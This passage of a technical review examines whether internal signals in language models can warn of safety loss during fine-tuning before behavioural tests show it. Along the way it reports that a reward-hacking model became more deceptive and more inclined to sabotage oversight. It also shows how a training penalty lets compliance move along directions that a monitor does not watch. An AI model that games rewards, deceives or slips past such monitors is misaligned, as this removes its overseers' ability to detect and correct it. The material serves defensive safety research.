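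In models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice, the toxic persona feature had already risen at 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature also rose in a model that had learned reward hacking (getting high marks by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task) from training on real coding tasks, and that model also scored 0% for misalignment.

These comparisons show that the feature can be more sensitive than the behavioural score. They don't show that it moves earlier during training, because they compare separate finished models, each trained on a different mixture. The extra sensitivity is still useful to a team deciding whether to use a dataset, since a raised feature at 5% incorrect data suggests that a dataset with more of the same material could cause visible harm.

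A score of 0% is also weaker evidence of good behaviour than it sounds. The score counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not other undesirable answers, such as wishing for more power. With one answer to each of the 44 prompts, a score of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6% on similar prompts. More samples would lower that limit, but only for the kinds of question in the test. The reward-hacking model is the clearest example of a change in behaviour that the main score did not cover. The researchers found that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, so the feature may have been tracking existing misbehaviour instead of predicting it.

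### Drift that runs ahead of the collapse

Two studies of training on harmless data follow drift along a fixed direction from step to step. One is the run in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on everyday instructions. To find the harmful direction in which its weights moved, they fine-tuned a copy of the starting model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the result:

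V = θ_harmful − θ₀

At each training step t, they measured how far the harmless run had moved the weights along it:

projection = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

They did this with two separate collections of harmful answers, and both directions gave the same pattern. They also checked that the directions affect behaviour. As they moved the original weights further along either one, the model became steadily less safe. Moving the weights along a comparison direction, made by training the model to prefer safe answers, had the opposite effect.

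| Stage of the run | Projection on the harmful direction | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Early | rises quickly from 0 to 6.0 | falls from 5.0 to 4.0 |
| Late | rises more slowly | falls from 4.0 to below 1.0 |

When the projection had reached 6, less than a quarter of the eventual safety loss had occurred. The projection on the safe direction stayed near zero throughout, so the model did not lose safety by moving back along the path preference training had taken. Wang, Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a "safety basin", a region of weights where the model stays safe despite some movement and outside which its safety collapses.

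This is a real lead in steps, but it would be hard to use as an alarm. We only know that a value of 6 matters because the collapse followed. To choose a threshold in advance, a team would need to know how far the weights move along the same direction in runs that stay safe. Much of the lead would also disappear if the team counted a fall in the score from 5 to 4.5 as the onset of harm.

Poppi and Lukas found an even earlier movement in activations. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), they argue that a model's long early training shapes its behaviour more deeply than alignment does, and that later fine-tuning tends to pull the model back towards that earlier behaviour. They define a reversion direction from the aligned model towards a reference that represents the early training, and measure the cosine between this direction and the drift in activations so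 far.

| Training step | Cosine of drift with the reversion direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 |
| 20 | 0.647 |
| 100 | 0.648 |

The drift had a clear component along the reversion direction after a single update. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along that direction during training, the cosine at step 100 was −0.211, and harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little effect on the task the model was learning. Like the results Du and colleagues got with their penalty, this suggests that the movement contributes to the loss of safety, but not that it can warn of it.

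The cosine was the same at steps 20 and 100, so it can't be used to measure how much damage occurred in between. The projection might be more informative. Poppi and Lukas compared their cosines with those of random directions, and all 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile. That is an easy test to pass, because in 4,096 dimensions about 99% of random directions have a cosine below 0.04. Comparison with harmless runs that kept their refusals is a harder test. Du and colleagues also found that the refusal direction drifts most in the first epoch, so early movement may be a general feature of fine-tuning.

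### Why behaviour could lag

An internal signal can move before behaviour does because refusal rates are bounded. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, and fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusal, ln(p/(1 − p)), at a steady rate until the model refuses only half the time. The log-odds fall from 6.9 to 0. Halfway through, they are 3.5, and the model still refuses 97% of the time. The compliance rate passes 10% only after 68% of the run. A signal that tracks the log-odds and triggers after a quarter of the change would therefore give a long warning, even though nothing sudden happens inside the model.

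In this example, the internal signal moves before behaviour because of the scale on which the team measures behaviour, and output probabilities would reveal the change just as well as activations would. The same measurement effect could also explain the Qwen3-8B run, where a steady drift preceded a steep fall in safety.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a theory in which the loss of safety itself starts very slowly, growing as the fourth power of training time. They describe a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by a set of ideal answers, and define the loss as the average fall in the log-probability that the model gives to them. They assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal answers exactly. The loss then equals the KL divergence between the aligned and the fine-tuned model on those prompts, and for a small change Δθ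 in the weights it is approximately:

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction of the weights.

The theory needs three conditions. A few directions must account for nearly all of the sensitivity in F. The first steps of fine-tuning must move the weights almost at right angles to those directions, so that the training looks safe. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then bend the weights' path towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call these together the alignment instability condition.

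They model training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously downhill on the fine-tuning loss. If g is the gradient of that loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the weights after time t have moved by:

Δθ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

By the second condition, the first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions. By the third, the second term contributes at least γt²/2, where γ measures how strongly the curvature bends the path, weighted by sensitivity. Movement along the sensitive directions therefore grows as t². Since the loss depends on the square of that movement, it grows as t⁴:

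loss ≥ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

(The paper's own version has an extra factor, λ, for the sensitivity of those directions. The formal definition of γ already includes the sensitivity, so the factor seems to count it twice, but this doesn't change the power of t.)

An invented 400-step run shows what this would mean for a monitor. Each column gives a quantity as a share of its value at step 400.

| Step | Total drift (grows as t) | Movement along sensitive directions (t²) | Safety loss (t⁴) |
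|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 300 | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A quarter of the way through the run, the loss is (1/4)⁴ = 1/256 of its final value. With an alarm set at 10% of each quantity's final value, total drift triggers it at step 40 and movement along the sensitive directions at step 126, while the loss itself reaches 10% at step 225. Total drift gives the longest warning but is the least useful signal, because it would grow just as fast in a harmless run. Movement along the sensitive directions gives about 100 steps of warning and should be much more specific.

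Springer and colleagues treat separately the case where the training data acts on alignment directly, as harmful answers do. In this case, the first step already moves along the sensitive directions. Movement grows as t and the loss as t², so a quarter of the way through training the loss is already 1/16 of its final value. In the same 400-step run, movement along the sensitive directions would trigger the alarm at step 40, and the loss would trigger it at step 126.

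### What the fourth-power law leaves open

The two theorems make fourth-power growth plausible under their stated conditions, but they don't prove that the loss grows at least that fast. The approximation for the loss omits terms as large as the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance grows as t, so the omitted terms could be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training. If the first step has exactly no effect on the model's answers to the alignment prompts, the t³ part disappears, because KL divergence can't be negative whichever way the weights move. The remaining omitted terms are then of order t⁴, but some of them could cancel the part that the theorem counts. The condition also allows a small initial movement, ε, along the sensitive directions, so the lower bound is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ.

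The theory's "loss" is also a KL divergence, not the attack success rate. By the inequality in the section on output probabilities, if the KL grows as t⁴, harmful behaviour can change at most as t². Movement along the sensitive directions also grows as t², so the theory doesn't guarantee that monitoring those directions would reveal a change before refusals change. For the monitor to move first, there would have to be another reason, such as the bounded refusal rates described above.

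Some of the assumptions are doubtful for real fine-tuning. No deployed model matches its ideal answers exactly, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough. Training programs also take discrete steps on small batches and usually rescale each gradient, so the step number is only a rough substitute for t. The assumption that the first steps avoid the sensitive directions conflicts with *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026), which found that the directions that strengthen safe behaviour in five Llama and Qwen models also strengthen useful behaviour. Learning a harmless task could therefore move a model along the sensitive directions from the first step, in which case the faster t² growth would apply.

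Direct evidence covers parts of the theory but not its timing. Springer and colleagues estimated F for two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters and confirmed that a few directions dominate. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and scored how much the total weight change overlapped with those directions after each run. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* tested curvature in Pythia-70M, a model far smaller than the others discussed here. While training on general text undid an earlier round of fine-tuning, curvature explained more of the loss if the earlier round had used a higher share of specialised data. This result supports the idea that curvature matters once the weights move, but not the claim that curvature steers them towards sensitive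 directions.

A simple, direct test would be to compute the KL divergence on harmful prompts at closely spaced checkpoints and plot it against the step number on log-log axes. Fourth-power growth would appear as a line with a slope of 4, and the harmful-data case as a line with a slope of 2.

### Rotations that do not match the behaviour

The search for an internal turning point has also produced a negative result. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in a small LoRA adapter as emergent misalignment set in. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same sign while repeatedly misaligning and realigning one model. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again, with about 700 steps in each phase. They also ran the reverse order. Every 25 steps,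 they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

They tracked two signals. The gradient norm is the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly the current data pushes the weights. The other signal measures whether the adapter's path is turning. With v as the adapter's vector at each step, it is the cosine between two differences:

turning = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

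A straight path gives −1 because the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of the current one, and a complete reversal gives 1. The formula uses the vector from five steps later, so even if the signal coincided exactly with the start of misalignment, a monitor would detect it five steps late.

The turning signal and the gradient norm both spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in the misalignment rate. In later phases the turning signal rose and fell many times, with larger swings in each round, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm jumped when the training data changed and was lower during the safe phase, so it mostly reflected the data. An alarm based on either signal would have gone off repeatedly without indicating which way the behaviour was moving.

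This result comes from one model and mainly one dataset. The paper's text also compares the turning signal from runs with a very small adapter to misalignment rates from runs with a larger one, which may be a mistake. Neither signal uses a direction linked to refusal or to any trait, so the result doesn't rule out that signals based on such directions move before behaviour does. It is still good evidence against treating any sudden change during training as the moment when alignment breaks.

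In the first behavioural results, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Rao and colleagues discovered that much of this apparent recovery came from the length of the answers, because the safe ones were much longer than the risky ones. When they rebuilt the safe data with answers of similar length, the model could again become misaligned after it had recovered, and the same happened with medical advice.

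A difference in answer length could distort a timing study in the same way. If the misalignment rate drops because the model has switched to long, cautious-sounding answers, a signal that stays high may be correct even though the model appears to have recovered. The choice of test also matters. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the models that gave reckless answers to harmless questions showed no strong change, so a researcher timing a signal against refusals in these runs would have had almost no behavioural change to compare it with.

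## From a signal to a decision

A signal that changes at the same time as behaviour gives no early warning, but it can still reduce the amount of behavioural testing. Nghiem and colleagues recommend running their trait-space monitor on every checkpoint and the behavioural test only on those it flags. Messenger recommends a similar screen for finished models, but advises also testing those that pass, because the scanner can miss models like DarkIdol.

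### A cheap check before an expensive one

A team that fine-tunes a model could proceed like this:

1. Test the behaviour of the aligned reference, because a drift signal only measures change from it.
2. Fine-tune several copies of the reference on harmful and harmless data, using the same training method as the planned run, and record the signal and the behaviour at every checkpoint.
3. Use these calibration runs to set the alarm threshold.
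4. In the real run, read the signal at every checkpoint and test behaviour wherever it crosses the threshold.
5. Also test behaviour at a few checkpoints chosen in advance, whatever the signal shows, and always at the last one.

Only the fifth step can reveal bad checkpoints that the signal misses. If a team tests 60 checkpoints that raised no alarm and finds none of them bad, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of bad ones among all such checkpoints. The 60 should come from many different runs, because neighbouring checkpoints in one run are nearly the same model.

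The threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If missing a bad checkpoint is k times as bad as having to run a test, a test is worth running when the chance that the checkpoint is bad exceeds 1/k. For k = 100, that means testing every checkpoint with more than a 1% chance of being bad. Nghiem and colleagues chose their 6% threshold with a score that gives precision (the share of alarms that are real) twice the weight of recall (the share of bad checkpoints that raise an alarm). That makes sense for an alarm that stops training, but the opposite weighting would be better for one that only triggers a test.

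A stricter threshold can cancel the time saved by scanning, as Messenger's 14 models show. Six of them score below the pass mark of 3.5 and would go on to a behavioural test, but this misses DarkIdol and the edited Gemma. Messenger advises using the lower end of each score's 95% interval instead. Twelve models then fall below the mark, including those two, but scanning 14 models and testing 12 takes about as long as testing all 14. One of the two models that still pass, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complied with 57% of the requests.

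A model that passes both kinds of check may still be unsafe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) found that static behavioural and probe checks can pass models that small interventions make harmful.

### What each check costs

Calibration takes the most work. For each model, the calibration runs of Nghiem and colleagues required 11,232 answers (12 runs × 13 checkpoints × 72 questions), and GPT-4o graded each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. Testing every checkpoint of one ordinary run in the same way takes 936 answers, so calibration requires as much testing as 12 ordinary runs, plus the compute to train the calibration runs.

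Once the monitor is calibrated, reading a checkpoint takes very little work. If a team still tests a quarter of its checkpoints, because of alarms and scheduled tests, the monitor will have saved as many answers as its calibration used after 16 runs. A developer who fine-tunes the same model every week would reach that point in about four months. A firm that fine-tunes a model only once would need fewer answers if it tested the model directly.

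Messenger's scanner needs no calibration on the user's own runs and takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. A behavioural test of 20 prompts takes two to three minutes and can only detect severe damage. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% requires about 300 prompts, which would take 30 to 45 minutes at the same speed. For a run with 13 checkpoints, that is 6.5 to 10 hours of testing, compared with two to nine minutes of scanning.

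Behavioural tests are much more practical at the end of a run. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medical, legal and coding data in turn. After each round, they gave the model 200 harmful prompts and had a guard model classify the answers. Each check took about 4.8 minutes, and the three together made up about 3% of a pipeline that ran for 7 hours and 47 minutes. Since the test takes so little time, there is little reason to skip it between rounds, and an internal signal is most useful for the many checkpoints within a round.

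### How many alarms are real

How much a team can trust an alarm depends on the monitor's error rates and on how common bad checkpoints are. The trait-space monitor missed 1.8% of bad checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of good ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 checkpoints are bad, it would flag about 49 bad ones and 19 good ones, so 72% of its alarms would be real. If only 10 are bad, it would flag nearly all 10 and about 20 good ones, so only 33% of its alarms would be real.

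The table also gives the results for boosted trees, with their higher false-alarm rate of 11.6%.

| Share of checkpoints that are bad | Real alarms, random forest | Real alarms, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (the test set) | 98% | 88% |
| 5% | 72% | 31% |
| 1% | 33% | 8% |

Nearly half the checkpoints in the test set were bad because the researchers chose datasets meant to cause misalignment. A team that fine-tunes on ordinary business data should expect far fewer, and most of its alarms could be false. False alarms are tolerable if each alarm only triggers a test. Even in the 1% case, a team using the random forest would test about 30 checkpoints instead of 1,000. But if each alarm stopped the run, two out of three stops would be mistakes.

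The 2.0% is uncertain. Checkpoints from the same run tend to raise alarms together, so the number of runs matters more than the number of checkpoints. Twelve of the test runs stayed safe throughout, and none raised an alarm. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, (1 − p)¹² = 0.05, zero alarms in 12 runs is compatible with false alarms in up to 22% of safe runs. All 12 were also the easy number-sequence runs.

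### When the new run differs from the calibration runs

Nghiem and colleagues also tested how well their monitor works when the training changes. The table shows the random forest's results at the 6% threshold, except where noted in the last column.

| Change since calibration | Missed | False alarms | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% | 8.9% missed, 2.6% false alarms (new threshold) |
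| Larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0.0% | 16.4% missed, 0.0% false alarms (recalibrated) |
| Larger model, Phi-4 14B | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% missed, 5.9% false alarms (recalibrated) |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0.0% | 21% missed, 10% false alarms (recalibrated, threshold 22%) |

With full fine-tuning, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its predicted misalignment rates were too low. Boosted trees did about as badly, missing 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% eliminated more than half of the misses. But the researchers chose 3.5% using the test labels, which a team using the monitor would not have, so the resulting 8.9% miss rate is optimistic. The training method also changed which datasets were dangerous. Training on number sequences never pushed Llama's misalignment rate over 6% with LoRA,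 but with full fine-tuning its final rate averaged 9.3%, and the monitor missed 23 dangerous checkpoints in those runs.

Results from the two 14-billion-parameter models show that a model's family is a poor guide to whether a monitor will transfer. Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the four models used for calibration, yet the monitor missed all 55 of the dangerous checkpoints from the larger Qwen 14B. It missed none from Phi-4, which belongs to a different family. The choice of regressor also mattered, and one that fits the calibration models closely may be the worst choice for a new model. The linear regressor was the weakest of the three on the calibration models, but it missed only 34.5% of Qwen 14B's dangerous checkpoints, while boosted trees missed 94.5%.

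Longer training causes the opposite error, false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four original models on 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca for 626 steps, five times as long as before. The models drifted far but did not become misaligned, and an alarm based only on distance along the main drift axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers then gave a classifier the distance, the step number, and the drift per step, and added a long harmless run to the calibration data. It missed no dangerous checkpoints in runs of the same length on risky financial advice. On Alpaca, it raised no false alarms in three of the models and flagged 2.8% of checkpoints in Gemma.

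That result depends heavily on the threshold. The classifier flags a checkpoint when it estimates more than a 50% chance that the checkpoint is dangerous. At 40%, it would have flagged a quarter of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and at 60% it would have missed a quarter of Llama's dangerous ones. The test also used only one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the 50% threshold could easily fail on a different dataset.

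The monitor failed completely on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, probably because it measures drift from the starting point, and a misaligned model can stay misaligned without drifting. Even after recalibration, it flagged every safe checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%. The best balance came at about 22%, but the threshold in this experiment also defines what counts as dangerous, so a model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time would count as safe.

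In most of these cases, the ranking of checkpoints held up better than the threshold, as with the frozen probes whose old thresholds stopped working after fine-tuning. A team that changes the training method, the model or the length of training will therefore probably need to reset at least the threshold, using some behavioural results from the new set-up.

### Which model to compare with

Many models go through several rounds of fine-tuning, for example when a firm adds new data every few months. After each round, the team can compare the model with the original or with the previous version. If they compare it only with the previous version, each change can look harmless even as the changes add up to a large one.

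Suppose the refusal direction after each of five rounds has a cosine of 0.95 with the direction from the round before. That is a turn of 18.2°. If all the turns go the same way, they add up to 91°, and the cosine with the original direction is about 0. If each turn instead goes off at right angles to all the earlier ones, which is roughly what independent turns do in a space with thousands of dimensions, each round multiplies the cosine by 0.95:

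cos θ = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Messenger's scanner rejects a model whose direction has a cosine below 0.8 with the reference. Here, that rule would never raise an alarm if the reference were the previous round's direction. With the original direction as the reference, it would raise one after the third round if the turns add up and after the fifth if they are independent.

The limit that KL divergence places on harm weakens in the same way. If each of five rounds has a KL of 0.02 nats per response from the one before, the rate of harmful answers can rise by at most 0.10 in each round, but it could rise by as much as 0.50 over all five, even though each round looked acceptable.

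SafeAnchor's training penalty limits the KL divergence between the current model and the previous round's, while its alarm compares the refusal rate with the original model's. The alarm goes off when the rate falls by more than 5% of the original value. When it does, the team trains the model for about 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and the new data. After each round, Guo and colleagues also recompute the weight directions linked to safety and merge them with the old ones to protect both. Across five repetitions of the three rounds, the alarm went off three times in 15 checks. The final safety score, which averages refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, was 85.2 for the Llama model, against 91.4 before fine-tuning and 43.6 after ordinary fine-tuning.

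Changes in safety do not always accumulate evenly over several rounds of fine-tuning. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. Both models ended with a higher attack success rate than they started with, and much of the variation depended on which task came last. A safety test after the second round is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model will be after the third.

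The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) started from a model trained on 1,000 safe answers to harmful requests and 9,000 harmless examples, then fine-tuned it further on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from Alpaca. It reports that safety stayed fairly stable with little new data, fell fastest in a middle range and then levelled off. A clean test early in training therefore doesn't justify testing less often later.

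Even comparing the refusal direction with the original model's can mislead. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested two ways of protecting safety, each using the same 500 extra examples per round. One trained the model on safe answers, and the other kept its outputs close to the original model's. In Mistral, the first method turned the refusal direction further, but it lowered the attack success rate by 51.1 points on average, compared with 5.4 for the second. An alarm based on the cosine with the original direction would have favoured the model that was more vulnerable to attacks. The alarm would not have been entirely wrong, because the first method also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that only sound dangerous by 53.4 points. The behavioural test should therefore include harmless requests, since testing only for harmful compliance would miss this.

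### Signals used as penalties

Researchers often turn an internal signal into a training penalty that keeps the signal from moving. This can protect the model, but the signal is then no longer independent evidence that the protection worked.

In an unpenalised run, drift along the refusal direction is informative because the training data moves the direction and the behaviour together. A penalty breaks that link, because training can now lower its loss by any route that leaves the signal alone. Suppose a model can learn to comply with harmful requests by moving along two directions, by amounts a and b, and that full compliance requires a + b = 1. The team monitors only a. If training finds the smallest movement that works, it minimises a² + b², which gives a = b = 0.5. If the team adds a penalty λa², the solution becomes:

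a = 1/(2 + λ), b = (1 + λ)/(2 + λ)

With λ = 8, a falls to 0.1 and b rises to 0.9. The model complies as fully as before, but the signal has dropped by 80%, so an alarm the team set at 0.3 in unpenalised runs does not go off.

The harmful run by Lu and colleagues, in which the penalised distance barely changed, is a real case of this. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's penalty on movement inside the refusal subspace worked much better, but it was the behavioural test that showed this. The penalty would have kept that movement small whether or not the model still refused.

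A team can penalise one quantity and monitor another. Guo and colleagues compute their penalty from output probabilities on one set of examples and base their alarm on the refusal rate on a different set. Two closely related signals would not be independent enough. For example, a penalty on the refusal direction at layer 12 will probably also hold down the projection at layer 13.

Selecting models by a signal also weakens it, but more mildly. If a team trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the least measured drift, its low reading is partly luck, and it may behave no better than the others.

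### After the alarm

When a behavioural test confirms an alarm, the simplest response is to return to the last checkpoint that passed and change the data or the training method. A team can also try to repair the damaged model. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for testing and repairing models. It scores a model's refusals on seven public benchmarks and its abilities on a few standard tests, and includes tools for locating the refusal direction. It offers four kinds of repair: patching the weights, repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint, training the model to forget harmful answers, and editing activations while the model runs.

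The researchers used SafeTune to measure how much the refusal rate fell after one epoch of LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data. The table gives the average refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
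| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The same kind of data can do almost no harm to one model and severe harm to another, as the column for code shows. The team therefore has good reason to calibrate on the model it will fine-tune, and a fixed list of safe datasets is unlikely to be reliable across models.

General benchmarks can also miss damage in the area where a model will work. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Refusals of general harmful requests fell by only four points, to 87.5%. On prompts that tried to elicit unfair lending, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Refusals of these prompts fell from 8.3% to zero. All the percentages match a test of 24 prompts, so that is a change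 from two refusals to none. The original model already did badly on the lending prompts, which a team would discover only by testing it on them first.

Repairs need testing as well. Training on 8,000 medical consultations cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 87.0% to 57.5%. A weight patch that took about four seconds raised the rate to 72.0% without lowering the model's score on medical questions. A different patch at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. Internal signals are a poor way to judge such repairs, because a repair that strengthens the refusal direction will raise the projection along it even if the model still gives harmful answers.

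SafeTune's licence allows free use for research, evaluation and audit, but commercial use requires a separate agreement. Its published results come from one random seed and one fine-tuning recipe. Seth and colleagues did not test whether repairs last through further rounds of fine-tuning, or whether their advice on choosing a repair holds for models that someone else has fine-tuned.
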